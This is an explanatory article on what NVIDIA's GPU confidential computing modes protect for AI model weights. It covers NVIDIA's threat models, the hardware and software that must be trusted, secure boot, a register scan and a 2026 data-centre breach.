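# What NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Does and Does Not Protect for Model Weights

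## What is GPU confidential computing, and what would protecting model weights mean?

GPU confidential computing is a way of running programs on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic in modern AI, so that whoever operates the server can neither read nor alter the code and data inside. NVIDIA brought it to market in 2023 with the H100, a data-centre GPU from its Hopper generation, and has since extended it in the Blackwell and Rubin generations. It is useful to banks and hospitals, which hold records they are not allowed to show to a cloud company, and to AI developers, whose trained models are valuable and often have to run on someone else's machines.

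A thief would want a large language model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The model consists of a fairly short program, often much like published ones, and billions of weights that the program uses in its multiplications. The money spent on training went into producing those weights. They are stored as a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without permission or retrain it to remove its safety behaviour. The developer has no way to recall the copy.

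### Where encryption stops helping

The weights file is easy to protect most of the time. Symmetric encryption uses one secret key to scramble and unscramble data, which is unreadable without the key. A digital signature is a short value that the holder of a private key attaches to a message. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check who signed the message and that it has not changed since. With these tools, a developer can store the weights on an untrusted disk and send them over an untrusted network. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) uses the standard names for these two situations, data at rest and data in motion, but the tools that protect data in those states do not protect data in use.

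A GPU multiplies by a large share of the model's weights to produce each word of an answer, so it needs their actual values. Schemes for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but NVIDIA's confidential mode does not use them. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of how that mode works on the H100, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) from IBM and Ohio State University state that code and data must end up unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. On the H100, that memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. NVIDIA said in its 2023 announcement that it leaves HBM unencrypted even in confidential mode because it considers memory inside the package safe from everyday physical attack tools.

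So the weights do sit somewhere in the clear, and the protection consists in controlling who can reach that place.

### The confidential virtual machine, and the device outside it

A customer who rents a server usually gets a virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor divides the physical machine into several virtual machines and runs underneath them. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read every virtual machine's memory, so an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's powers, can copy the weights from memory even if the customer's disk is encrypted.

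A confidential virtual machine, or confidential VM, takes that power away from the hypervisor and relies on the CPU for isolation. As Gu and colleagues describe, each confidential VM has its own temporary key, and an encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller encrypts data written to the VM's private memory and decrypts data read from it. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. A protected space of this kind is called a trusted execution environment. The industry's definition of confidential computing also requires this environment to be hardware-based and to support attestation, a signed statement of the hardware and the software it runs, which a remote party can check.

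The protected space used to include only the CPU and its memory. GPUs, disks and network cards connect to the CPU over PCIe, a standard high-speed link. For efficiency, they normally use direct memory access, reading and writing main memory without the CPU moving each byte. Because the host controls these devices, it could use them to read or change a confidential VM's memory, so the CPU blocks them from the VM's private memory.

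This causes little trouble for a disk or a network card, which can store or send data without reading it. The VM encrypts the data before putting it in a shared buffer for the device to collect. A GPU, however, has to compute on the data, so it needs an unencrypted copy. Before Hopper, a customer who wanted to use a commercial NVIDIA GPU with a confidential VM therefore had to send the weights, unencrypted, out of the protected space to a device that the host could inspect.

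Hopper's confidential mode closes this gap with changes on both sides of the PCIe link. Hardware firewalls on the GPU block the host from most of the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the confidential VM, agrees on temporary session keys with the GPU. The weights then cross PCIe encrypted, through a *bounce buffer* in ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU also produces an attestation report, so the owner of the weights can check the machine before releasing the key to the weights file. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the mode requires a CPU with Intel's or AMD's confidential VM technology. If the confidential VM is compromised, the whole arrangement fails, because the VM holds the weights before the GPU does.

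### The parties

The *weight owner*, usually the developer, wants to keep the weights secret. The *server operator* controls the host, which includes the operating system and hypervisor outside the protected machine, the management controller on the motherboard, and the administrators' accounts. Confidential computing treats the operator as a possible thief, whereas in most computing the customer trusts the operator. Gu and colleagues note that the host can still stop the work at any time, and that neither the CPU's protections nor the GPU's are meant to prevent this.

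A weight owner who uses this arrangement to avoid trusting a cloud company's staff is, in effect, trusting the engineers of two chip companies instead. The CPU vendor, Intel or AMD, designs the VM's isolation and has to fix it when researchers find flaws. NVIDIA designs the GPU, signs the firmware the GPU will accept, gives each chip the secret key that proves its identity, and runs the online services that most customers use to check attestation reports.

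The remaining party is the *users*, who send prompts to the model and read its answers. They have no access to the weights when the system works as intended.

One organisation can fill two of these roles, which changes the problem. If a hospital runs a developer's model on servers in its own building, the hospital is both operator and user, and it can examine the machine for as long as it likes. If the developer runs the model in its own data centre, it is both owner and operator, and confidential mode guards against a dishonest employee or a hacker who has taken over the host.

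### Secrecy, integrity and privacy

The secrecy of model weights, the integrity of the computation and the privacy of prompts are different aims, and a system can meet one while failing another. People who recommend confidential computing for AI tend to name several benefits together. NVIDIA's 2023 announcement, for example, offers the same product to protect both personal information in the inputs and the trained model as valuable property. Grouping them is reasonable at the hardware level, because weights and prompts are both data and the encryption treats them alike. Nertney and Mandakolathur's stated goals also cover all code and data in the VM. The host should not be able to read or alter any of it, and devices attached to the memory or PCIe lines should not leak it.

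Model weights must stay secret for as long as the model is in service, which may be months or years, and a single complete copy ends that secrecy permanently. But weights are large, which makes them slow to leak. A flaw that leaks one kilobyte per second would take 70 million seconds, a little over two years, to leak a 70 GB model, but only two seconds to leak a user's prompt of two thousand characters. The same flaw could therefore be disastrous for user privacy but only a nuisance for the owner of the weights. However, the key that decrypts the weights may be only 32 bytes long, and a thief who already has the encrypted file needs only that key.

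Integrity means that the host cannot change the program, the weights or the results. A weight owner who cares only about secrecy still needs much of this protection, because a host that could replace the program in the VM could install one that writes the weights to disk. Some integrity failures would not expose the weights, however. For example, a host might be able to corrupt a result by repeating or dropping some commands on their way to the GPU.

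Users may want to hide their prompts from the server operator, and confidential mode protects prompts from the operator just as it protects weights. Users may also want to hide their prompts from the weight owner, who typically chose the software inside the VM. That software could log every prompt and send it to the weight owner even when every hardware protection works as designed. Users who worry about this need to know what the software does, and attestation and published code help with that more than encryption does. Some users run a model whose weights anyone can download, so they have no weight secrecy to protect.

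An argument or test that supports one of these aims therefore needs to be rechecked before anyone applies it to another. Protecting weights means preventing the server operator, or anyone else who gains some access to the server, from obtaining a usable copy.

### A model of 70 billion weights

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM, so the model fits on one GPU and leaves about 10 GB for the working data of conversations in progress and the small part of GPU memory that stays outside the protected region. Because the model fits on one GPU, the weights cross only one exposed link, the PCIe connection from the confidential VM to the GPU, and they are encrypted while they cross it.

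If the developer instead keeps two bytes per weight, for greater precision, the file is 140 GB and the developer has to split it over at least two H100s. The GPUs must then constantly exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, which on large servers runs through separate switch chips called NVSwitches. Whether anyone can read that traffic depends on the hardware generation.

On Hopper, the only confidential mode for several GPUs assigns a complete server, with all eight GPUs and four switches, to a single confidential VM. A 140 GB model that would fit on two GPUs therefore occupies a machine with 640 GB of GPU memory.

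### From research designs to whole racks

Researchers were working on confidential computing for GPUs some years before NVIDIA sold a solution. In *Graviton*, Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018) proposed new hardware features that would let a GPU run protected work. They could not build these into a commercial chip, so they emulated them on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs and measured a slowdown of 17 to 33 percent, mostly from encrypting and decrypting traffic to and from the GPU. Their design was stricter than NVIDIA's later one in at least one respect, because it was meant to isolate the work even from the GPU's driver, whereas NVIDIA puts its driver inside the confidential VM and relies on it. In *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs*, Jang, Tang and colleagues (2019) instead changed the path between CPU and GPU and left the GPU itself unmodified. According to Gu and colleagues, that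 design had no defence against hardware attacks on PCIe or on the GPU's memory.

Only the manufacturer, NVIDIA, could change the chip. It released the H100's confidential mode for early access in July 2023 and for general use in early 2024, with version 12.4 of CUDA, its software platform for GPU programs. The mode covered one GPU per confidential VM, which was enough for the 70 GB version of the model but not for the 140 GB version.

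In 2025, NVIDIA added support for larger models with Protected PCIe, the eight-GPU Hopper mode. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, which NVIDIA said was for performance.

Blackwell was meant to fix this, but its history shows that a design document can describe features customers can't yet use. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a Blackwell mode that supported up to eight GPUs in one confidential VM and also encrypted NVLink. Release notes from the same month for the software customers could install (NVIDIA, 2025) allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential VM, a limit the company called temporary. By 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink as supported on its B200 and B300 servers. The same post advertises up to 98 percent of normal speed. NVIDIA's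 own measurements, on a model with 397 billion weights, show throughput losses of between 1 and 7.5 percent. These are far below Graviton's figure, though the workloads and hardware are too different for a strict comparison.

Inline PCIe encryption has taken longer to arrive. With it, the link hardware encrypts the data, so the bounce buffer is no longer needed. The white paper lists it as an option for Blackwell with a suitable CPU. But Gu and colleagues note that, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590, both Hopper and Blackwell still moved encrypted data only through bounce buffers. They add that Linux first gained support for PCIe link encryption in February 2026.

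The newest generation is Vera Rubin. Its main product, the NVL72, joins 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs in one rack. NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across the full rack, compared with a maximum of eight GPUs for Blackwell. In May 2026 NVIDIA (2026) said that the system encrypts data on its high-speed links and named eleven cloud providers adopting its confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. On 17 November 2026 NVIDIA reported that the NVL72 had shipped. Customers who have the hardware may not yet be able to turn on the rack-wide mode, since Blackwell's multi-GPU software came after the chip.

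## Which attackers does NVIDIA say it stops, and which does it leave out?

A threat model states which attacks a product should withstand. NVIDIA published one for confidential mode in July 2023 in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), which described the feature for early customers. Nertney and Mandakolathur repeated it almost word for word in August 2025. It covers five kinds of attack: software attacks, basic physical attacks, software rollback, cryptographic attacks, and data rollback and replay. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. The lists don't include definitions, so readers have to infer what each term means from the surrounding text.

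### The attacks in scope

Software attacks matter most for weights, because anyone who controls the host can try them without touching the machine. Suppose an administrator wants to copy the 70 GB model from an H100's memory. Reading the memory over PCIe fails, because the GPU's firewalls block the request. Switching confidential mode off to read what is left in memory fails too. The host can switch the mode, either with a command over PCIe or through the server's management controller, but Nertney explains that the switch takes effect only when the GPU resets, and that the GPU then locks its memory until the firmware has wiped it.

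The papers' main example of a physical attack is a PCIe bus analyser, a device that sits between the host and the GPU and records all the traffic between them. Engineers use these analysers to debug new chips, so they are easy to get. A technician who fitted one before the model loaded would record all 70 GB, but in encrypted form. NVIDIA encrypts the data with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects tampering, using a 256-bit key that the recording does not contain.

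Both papers set a wider goal than this. They state that interposers on PCIe and on DDR memory, the server's main memory, cannot leak data or code. Main memory matters here because the weights pass through the confidential VM's memory on their way to the GPU. Both papers leave its protection to the CPU vendors, so Intel or AMD has to meet that part of NVIDIA's goal. Researchers have since used interposers to attack that protection.

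In a software rollback, the attacker loads an old version with a known vulnerability. For example, if NVIDIA fixed a firmware flaw that had let the host read protected GPU memory, an operator who wanted the weights might try to load the firmware from before the fix. Checking the signature is not enough to stop this, because NVIDIA signed the old version too. Nertney calls attestation a critical step partly because it lets the customer check that the versions are the expected ones. The weight owner therefore has to decide which versions to accept, since accepting any signed firmware gives up much of this protection.

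Cryptographic attacks target the encryption. AES-GCM combines the key with a second number, the initialization vector, which must be different for every message. If a sender uses the same key and vector twice, an eavesdropper can combine the two encrypted messages so that the encryption cancels out, leaving the difference between the originals. If one message held a layer from a published model and the other held a developer's secret, retrained version of that layer, the eavesdropper could calculate the secret layer.

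NVIDIA's vector is 96 bits long, which allows about 8 × 10²⁸ values, and it changes with each message. Loading the 70 GB model in four-kilobyte messages would use about 17 million of those values, and NVIDIA's software can replace the key before they run out. Running out is therefore not a practical worry, though a programming mistake that repeated a value would be.

Replay means recording a valid encrypted message and sending it again later. For example, after a developer replaces one layer of a running model to remove a dangerous ability, the host could resend the recording of the old layer. Each end of the connection keeps its own count of messages and uses it to decrypt, so a message that arrives out of turn fails verification. This defence protects the model's integrity, not its secrecy.

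### The attacks left out

Denial of service does little harm to the secrecy of the weights. The host can always stop the work, for instance by cutting the GPU's power, but Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the keys sit in slots the hypervisor cannot reach, and that the hardware destroys them when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets. Stopping the work therefore does not give the operator the model, and the developer still has the original file.

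Sophisticated physical attacks are a more serious omission, because NVIDIA does not say where "basic" ends. Using a PCIe analyser is basic, and opening the GPU package to probe the unencrypted HBM is presumably sophisticated, but many attacks fall in between, such as disturbing a chip's voltage to cause an error the attacker can exploit. The papers give no budget, skill level or amount of time for classifying them.

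An attack that needs a specialist laboratory one year may need only hobbyist equipment a few years later, and a weight owner cannot tell from the wording whether NVIDIA would then consider it in scope. Locked doors and vetted technicians give a developer some protection at a large cloud company, but none against a hospital that runs the model in its own building.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

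The scope lists stayed the same, but NVIDIA changed the text around them in ways that affect what a customer can expect.

In 2023, Nertney named "PCIe or NVLink connections" as places where an attacker might read a customer's data. The matching passage in the later paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur mentions only PCIe, which fits the products better because Hopper's Protected PCIe mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. But the same paragraph still includes the sentence "Any request or response that enters or exits the GPU must be encrypted", which is untrue of NVLink in that mode, according to the paper's own earlier description. A developer who planned to run the 140 GB model on Hopper and read only the threat section would wrongly conclude that NVLink traffic is encrypted.

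NVIDIA also stopped listing shared GPUs. Nertney described three ways to assign GPUs to a virtual machine (VM): one GPU, several, or part of one. The last relied on vGPU, NVIDIA's software for dividing a GPU among VMs, and on SR-IOV, a hardware standard for sharing a device. He wrote that every H100 would support all three, with confidential mode available in each. The 2025 version lists only whole GPUs, and a footnote rules out sharing a GPU between VMs.

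Protecting only whole GPUs is a narrower promise than protecting shared ones, but it is easier to keep. If two customers could share a GPU, a competitor could rent the other half and look for traces of the model in any hardware the two halves shared. When each customer gets a whole GPU, no other customer's VM uses the chip at the same time. However, a developer with a 10 GB model has to take the entire 80 GB H100.

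The CPU requirement changed too. In 2023 an AMD processor had to support SEV-SNP. In 2025 Nertney and Mandakolathur require only SEV, AMD's older technology, and recommend SEV-SNP as protection against attacks on memory integrity. But elsewhere in the paper they write that confidential mode relies on SEV-SNP. The difference matters because a host that can alter the VM's program may be able to make it reveal the weights. It would be safer for a weight owner to treat the recommendation as a requirement.

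Some of these changes may have been made before August 2025, since NVIDIA also issued a version in February 2024. The 2023 paper was also partly a plan, and it opens with a warning that early software might not support everything the paper claimed. It advises developers to use only representative data and code until the general release.

### What NVIDIA means by "Side-Channel Attacks"

In security research, a side channel is a leak through a by-product of a computation, such as how long it takes, how much power it draws or which parts of a cache it uses. Both white papers have a passage headed "Side-Channel Attacks", but it is not about these leaks.

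Its main subject is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the server's motherboard with its own memory and network connection. Technicians use it to manage machines remotely. Someone who logs in to it can see the server's screen, cut the power, update firmware and query the GPUs. Nertney called this route a "sideband", engineers' term for a management connection that runs beside the main one. The 2025 version changed the word to "side channel", which matches the heading but is further from what security researchers mean by "side channel".

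In confidential mode, the GPU closes every management path that could reach customer data and limits the others to anonymous information about the card's health. It also disables JTAG, a standard connection for debugging chips. An intruder who logged in to the management controller while the 70 GB model was running could perhaps learn the GPU's temperature, but could not request the contents of its memory. This protection is useful because management controllers are a realistic target. In February 2025, NVIDIA released firmware fixes for two flaws in its eight-GPU Hopper servers. GBHackers' *NVIDIA Issues Warning About Severe Security Flaws Enabling Code Attacks* describes the more serious flaw as a management-controller exploit, with a severity score of 8.1 out of 10.

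Nertney and Mandakolathur do use the term in its usual sense in the next passage, on performance counters, which are hardware counters that programmers use to find out why a program is slow. They note that someone could use the counters to infer what the GPU is doing and that the counters could "provide an avenue for side-channel attacks". Full confidential mode therefore disables them. A separate developer mode, CC-DevTools, keeps the encryption running but makes the counters available again, so a weight owner needs to know which mode a server is in and can't tell from encrypted traffic alone.

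NVIDIA clearly knows about this kind of leak, but neither scope list mentions timing or caches. The 2025 list of exclusions contains only "Sophisticated physical attacks" and "Denial of service attacks". The white papers omit timing and cache leaks without explicitly excluding them.

It is safer for a weight owner to assume that NVIDIA has not promised to prevent leaks through measurements such as GPU response time. NVIDIA's silence on them could be read as a promise to stop them, because a host program that times the GPU's responses is software, and software attacks are in scope. But such a promise would give little assurance, because the 2025 paper describes no defence against these measurements apart from disabling the counters, whereas it explains the defences against snooping and replay in some detail.

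### How an honest operator becomes a hostile host

An intruder who takes over the hypervisor has the same powers as a dishonest cloud operator, and the cloud company may not notice for days. A product designed to stop a dishonest operator is therefore useful even though large cloud companies have strong reasons not to steal from their customers.

A similar attack happened in South Korea in late 2026. NHN Cloud runs the country's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, which, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026), serves around 200 institutions and commercial clients and added NVIDIA B300 GPUs in August. The company disclosed a break-in on 6 December. *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Herald Business, dates the first attempt to 29 November. The attacker used a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to get into a container,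 a lightweight package that separates one application from others on the same operating system. Investigators later found malware on hypervisors, and some customers' virtual servers on those hypervisors had been communicating with outside machines.

It is not clear that the driver flaw gave the attacker access to the hypervisors. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) points out that NHN Cloud has not explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors, and has not named the flaw or the driver version. Faisal adds that the company revoked stolen credentials and suspended a tool its staff used to manage operations, so the attacker may have used an ordinary administrator's login for part of the attack.

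It is also uncertain what the attacker took. NHN Cloud has confirmed no leak of personal data, but that statement doesn't cover model weights. Faisal reports that the company described the content of services on the affected servers as exposed. None of these reports mentions confidential mode, so the incident doesn't show whether the mode works. It does show that the kind of attacker NVIDIA designed the mode for exists, and can appear at a national data centre even when its operator means no harm.

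Another customer could also take over a host. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes a flaw in NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager, the host program that divides GPUs among virtual machines. A malicious virtual machine could overflow part of this program's memory and possibly run its own code there. An earlier flaw in the same family of software, GCVE's *CVE-2024-0085*, could let unprivileged users carry out privileged operations on the host. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of either flaw when it assessed them, in August 2025 and August 2024 respectively. A customer in confidential mode has a whole GPU and does not need the Virtual GPU Manager, but another customer on the same server might be using it, and both customers depend on the same hypervisor.

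The Gwangju break-in is less reassuring about the driver. An ordinary container relies on a GPU driver in the underlying operating system. In NVIDIA's confidential arrangement, the driver runs inside the confidential VM, where it handles the weights and the session keys. If an attacker can run code in a container inside that VM and the driver has a similar flaw, blocking the hypervisor's access does not help, because the attacker is already inside the protected area.

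## Which hardware, firmware and software must be trusted?

NVIDIA's GPU driver is one of about a dozen parts that could expose the weights if something were wrong with them. Engineers call this set the *trusted computing base*. "Trusted" means only that the customer has to rely on these parts, whether or not anyone has shown that they are trustworthy.

Confidential mode removes the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the management controller from the list of components that must be trusted. The list still includes the CPU, a complete guest operating system, NVIDIA's software and several small processors inside the GPU.

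### The CPU and the guest operating system

The weights pass through the confidential VM's memory on their way to the GPU, so their protection depends first on the CPU. The CPU encrypts that memory and runs security firmware that sets up the VM and manages the keys. AMD runs this firmware on a small separate processor inside the CPU. Intel's version, the TDX module, runs on the main cores in a mode that the hypervisor cannot control. Both companies have published source code for much of this firmware, but not the chip designs. A serious flaw in the firmware or the chip could let the host read the 70 GB model as it passes through memory.

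The VM's operating system is usually Linux. Its source code is public but millions of lines long, and the kernel, the core of the system, can read everything in the VM. Gu and colleagues add that the VM has full rights to configure the GPU. An intruder who took over the guest kernel could therefore use the ordinary driver to copy the weights back from the GPU without breaking any encryption.

A cloud company may also put its own code inside the VM. *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a 2023 talk by an NVIDIA engineer and a Microsoft engineer (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud), describes how Microsoft does this on its Azure cloud. A small hypervisor runs inside each confidential VM, at a higher privilege level than the customer's Linux. Among other things, it provides a software version of the security chip that computers use to store keys and record what they loaded at startup. AMD's security processor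 measures this hypervisor, so a customer can check which version is running. But a weight owner who wants protection from Microsoft is still running Microsoft's code at the VM's most privileged level, and would need the source code to know what it does.

### Why AMD SEV needs SNP

NVIDIA's 2025 white paper requires only SEV on AMD processors and recommends SEV-SNP. Plain SEV is much weaker. It encrypts the VM's memory, but the hypervisor still controls the table that maps the VM's memory addresses to physical memory. The hypervisor can't read an encrypted page, but it can save a copy and put it back later, or make an address point to a different page. The VM then decrypts whatever is there and continues running.

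This kind of tampering could in principle expose weights as well as compromise integrity. The driver counts the messages it sends to the GPU and uses the count to give each encryption a fresh value. If the host restored an old copy of the memory page holding that count, the driver would encrypt new data with a value it had already used. The GPU would reject the message as out of sequence, but by then the host could have copied it from the bounce buffer and compared it with the earlier message encrypted with the same value.

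SEV-SNP adds a table where the processor records which VM owns each page and at what address. The processor refuses accesses that don't match the table. Plain SEV also lets the hypervisor read the CPU's registers, which may include parts of keys, whenever the VM pauses. AMD fixed this in SEV-ES, which SEV-SNP builds on.

NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list "AMD SEV/SEV-SNP" as a single entry for every confidential mode. Most AMD customers probably use SEV-SNP, since the AMD setup guide recommended in the notes is for SNP. But a weight owner who isn't running the server should check which one it uses.

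### NVIDIA's software inside the VM

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel modules, the parts of the driver that run inside the Linux kernel. One module starts the GPU's firmware and negotiates the session keys. Another, the unified memory driver, moves data between CPU and GPU memory as programs need it. A weight owner can read this code, remove unneeded features and compile it.

The CUDA runtime and the user-mode driver are closed-source libraries that the model-serving program loads and uses to transfer weights to the GPU. A fault in either could put unencrypted weights into shared memory, where the host could read them.

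Gu and colleagues found CUDA, which is closed source, much harder to check than the open kernel modules. They could add logging to the kernel modules and follow the data step by step. For CUDA, they had to modify the open software around it, including the encryption library OpenSSL, and observe the calls. They learned which keys CUDA requested but not exactly what it did with them, and they describe their account of how CUDA protects weights in transit as "reasoned speculation".

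### The engines inside the GPU

NVIDIA has published little about the GPU engines that carry out confidential mode. When a developer asked about two of them in the forum thread *About CE and SEC2*, NVIDIA answered, "Unfortunately, we do not document these further." Most of what outsiders know comes from Gu and colleagues, who logged what the driver sent to each engine and compared it with NVIDIA's patents.

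The *Foundation Security Processor* (FSP) starts before the other engines on the chip and checks the firmware that runs next. A flaw in the FSP could let an attacker load altered firmware and turn off the protections that depend on the FSP. Some of its code is in read-only memory, which NVIDIA cannot change after making the chip.

The *GPU System Processor* (GSP) manages the GPU. Its main program, the resource manager, is complex; Gu and colleagues extracted codes for 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit. The GSP and the driver also agree on the secret from which both derive the session keys, so an attacker who controlled the GSP could decrypt the weights as they crossed PCIe.

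*SEC2*, short for Secure Processor, decrypts some of the data arriving from the VM and checks that nobody has altered the commands. It also erases protected memory that programs have released, so if this erasure fails, pieces of the model could remain there.

The *copy engines* move data in and out of GPU memory and have their own encryption circuits. An H100 has eight available for protected transfers. If one failed to encrypt outgoing weights, they would be written to ordinary memory unencrypted.

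The FSP, GSP and SEC2 are small processors that run firmware signed by NVIDIA, which does not publish the source code. NVIDIA also lists encrypted firmware among the security features it introduced before Hopper. Encryption makes the firmware harder to analyze, both for attackers and for independent researchers, who often study compiled code when they have no source. The signature proves that the firmware came from NVIDIA, which helps against a dishonest host but not against mistakes in the firmware itself.

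### Secure boot, step by step

Secure boot keeps unsigned firmware off these engines by having each stage check the next before it runs. An NVIDIA engineer gave the H100's boot order in a 2024 forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* Gu and colleagues worked out more of the detail. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, written in 2026 for a newer open-source driver, also describes the process in more detail.

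1. Some boards have an external root of trust, a separate security chip made by Microchip. It controls the flash memory that stores the GPU's firmware, and it checks the FSP's firmware before the GPU does.
2. The FSP starts from its read-only code, which checks the same firmware again.
3. NVIDIA's driver, inside the confidential VM, places two GSP programs in unprotected memory: a small first-stage program and the resource manager. It sends the FSP the address of the first-stage program, with a hash (a short fingerprint of the file), a signature and a public key.
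4. The FSP copies the first-stage program, checks the signature and starts it. Making a copy first is important because the host can write to unprotected memory and could otherwise swap the program after the check.
5. The first-stage program copies the resource manager into GPU memory, checks it and starts it. The GSP can then negotiate keys with the driver.
6. The GSP starts SEC2. This happens entirely inside the GPU, and Gu and colleagues could not observe it.

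In step 3 the driver supplies the public key along with the signature. A forger could supply their own key and a matching signature, so the FSP must also confirm that the key belongs to NVIDIA, presumably by comparing it with a value fixed in the chip. The kernel documentation does not describe that comparison.

The host controls whether the GPU starts in confidential mode by changing a setting in a small memory chip on the GPU board. The attestation report records the mode, so the weight owner doesn't have to trust the host about it. This is especially important for detecting the developer mode, CC-DevTools, in which the confidential computing protections are off, according to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's slides.

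### Which engine sets the mode and signs the reports?

According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA said in the 2023 talk that the FSP sets up confidential mode and performs attestation, but its patents describe SEC2 as doing both. The patents are worded broadly enough to cover several designs. *Confidential computing using parallel processors with code and data protection* (2023), for example, describes the part that attests the GPU and enables the mode as "a combination of hardware, firmware, and microcode".

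The NVIDIA engineer on the forum gave yet another answer, that a section of the GSP's firmware signs the reports. The kernel documentation supports the talk on confidential mode, which it lists among the settings that software can reach through the FSP. The patents probably describe an earlier plan, since the 2023 slides show SEC2 in the diagram of the older Ampere GPU where the Hopper diagram shows the FSP.

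Gu and colleagues argue that the answer makes no difference to security, because the FSP and SEC2 are both inside the trusted boundary. That is true for someone deciding whether to trust the GPU as a whole, but the answer would matter if somebody found a flaw in one engine. For example, a bug in SEC2 would be more serious if SEC2 can use the GPU's secret identity key than if only the GSP can. With access to that key through SEC2, a thief might forge reports that appear to come from a genuine GPU and so obtain the key to the weights file.

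It is also unclear what changed with Blackwell. Gu and colleagues found signs in NVIDIA's driver that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, and suggested that NVIDIA was moving security work from the FSP to SEC2. More recent evidence suggests otherwise for data-centre chips. In a Linux patch titled *Hopper/Blackwell: integrate FSP boot path into boot()*, Hubbard (2026) wrote that both Hopper and Blackwell boot through the FSP "rather than SEC2". A later patch by Hubbard includes code for GB100, a data-centre Blackwell design.

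The SEC2 route exists on at least one Blackwell product. In the forum thread *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, the owner of a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's small desktop AI computer, posted an error log showing that SEC2 startup had timed out. But NVIDIA confirmed in another thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, that this machine has no confidential mode. So the code that Gu and colleagues noticed may have been written for a chip that does not protect weights this way.

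### How the GPU guards unencrypted weights

The H100 stores the weights unencrypted in protected GPU memory, which NVIDIA calls the Compute Protected Region. The GPU can therefore compute on them at full speed.

Firewalls on the PCIe and NVLink connections block the CPU and other GPUs from accessing the protected region of GPU memory. Once a compute engine, the part of the chip that does the multiplications, has used protected memory, it can't access memory outside the region, and any attempt raises a hardware error. Copy engines can move data out of the region, but they must encrypt it. A small part of GPU memory stays outside the region to hold encrypted commands and data in transit. NVIDIA had used a similar arrangement for years to stop people from copying films out of GPU memory during playback.

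If access control fails, no other protection remains. An attacker who gets around the firewall can use the weights without a key, which they would need to decrypt recorded traffic. A PCIe link running at full speed could copy all 70 GB in seconds.

NVIDIA leaves memory unencrypted on some products, but according to its release notes, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory chips, which are outside the GPU package.

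### What the register scan found

The host normally manages a GPU through its registers, small storage locations that hold settings and status. On the H100, it reaches them through a 16 MB range of addresses called BAR0. An attacker could use some registers to change how the GPU handles memory, for example, so confidential mode turns on a part of the PCIe firewall called the BAR0 decoupler. The decoupler hides most registers from the host but leaves a few accessible for jobs such as resetting the GPU.

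NVIDIA has not published a list of the registers that stay visible, so Gu and colleagues looked for them. They wrote a program that covers the whole range in 4,194,304 four-byte reads and ran it on an H100 with confidential mode off and then on. With the mode off, 7.94 percent of reads returned a value other than zero and 80.25 percent returned an error code. With it on, 99.78 percent returned zero, 0.19 percent returned an error code, and 1,042 locations, about 0.02 percent, still returned other values.

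The scan is good evidence that the firewall works as NVIDIA describes, at least for reading. Turning the mode on cut the number of locations that returned values from roughly 333,000 to 1,042, so the firewall removed more than 99 percent of what the host could see. This is a fairer measure than the 99.78 percent in Gu and colleagues' conference slides, which they describe as the share of control registers that the decoupler hides. Most of the addresses counted in that figure gave away nothing with the mode off either.

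The danger posed by the remaining 1,042 registers is less clear. Together they hold about four kilobytes at any moment, so they can't contain the model. A register could still help a thief if it revealed what the GPU was doing, or if writing to it changed what else the host could access. The scan only read registers, so it could not test the effects of writing to them. It also could not distinguish a hidden register from an unused address or a register that held zero. Gu and colleagues report no theft of data through the visible registers and ask NVIDIA to explain what each one does and why the host needs it.

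### The trusted computing base, layer by layer

| Layer | Maker | Can outsiders inspect it? | What a serious failure could mean for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU and its security firmware | Intel or AMD | Much of the firmware, but not the chip design | The host reads the weights in the VM's memory |
| Cloud company's layer inside the VM, where there is one | Microsoft, on Azure | Customers can check its version; knowing what it does requires the source code | The cloud company's code reads the weights or weakens the VM |
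| Guest operating system | Usually a Linux distributor | Yes | An intruder controls the VM and the GPU |
| Model-serving program | Weight owner or a supplier | Depends on the program | The program sends out the weights itself |
| NVIDIA kernel modules | NVIDIA | Yes | An attacker gets the session keys or control of the GPU |
| CUDA runtime and user-mode driver | NVIDIA | No | Weights enter shared memory unencrypted |
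| External root of trust, where there is one | Microchip | Unclear | Altered firmware passes one check, though the FSP still checks it |
| FSP | NVIDIA | No | Altered firmware runs on the GPU and turns off its protections |
| GSP | NVIDIA | No | An attacker gets the session keys and decrypts the weights in transit |
| SEC2 | NVIDIA | No | Pieces of the model stay in memory, or altered commands run |
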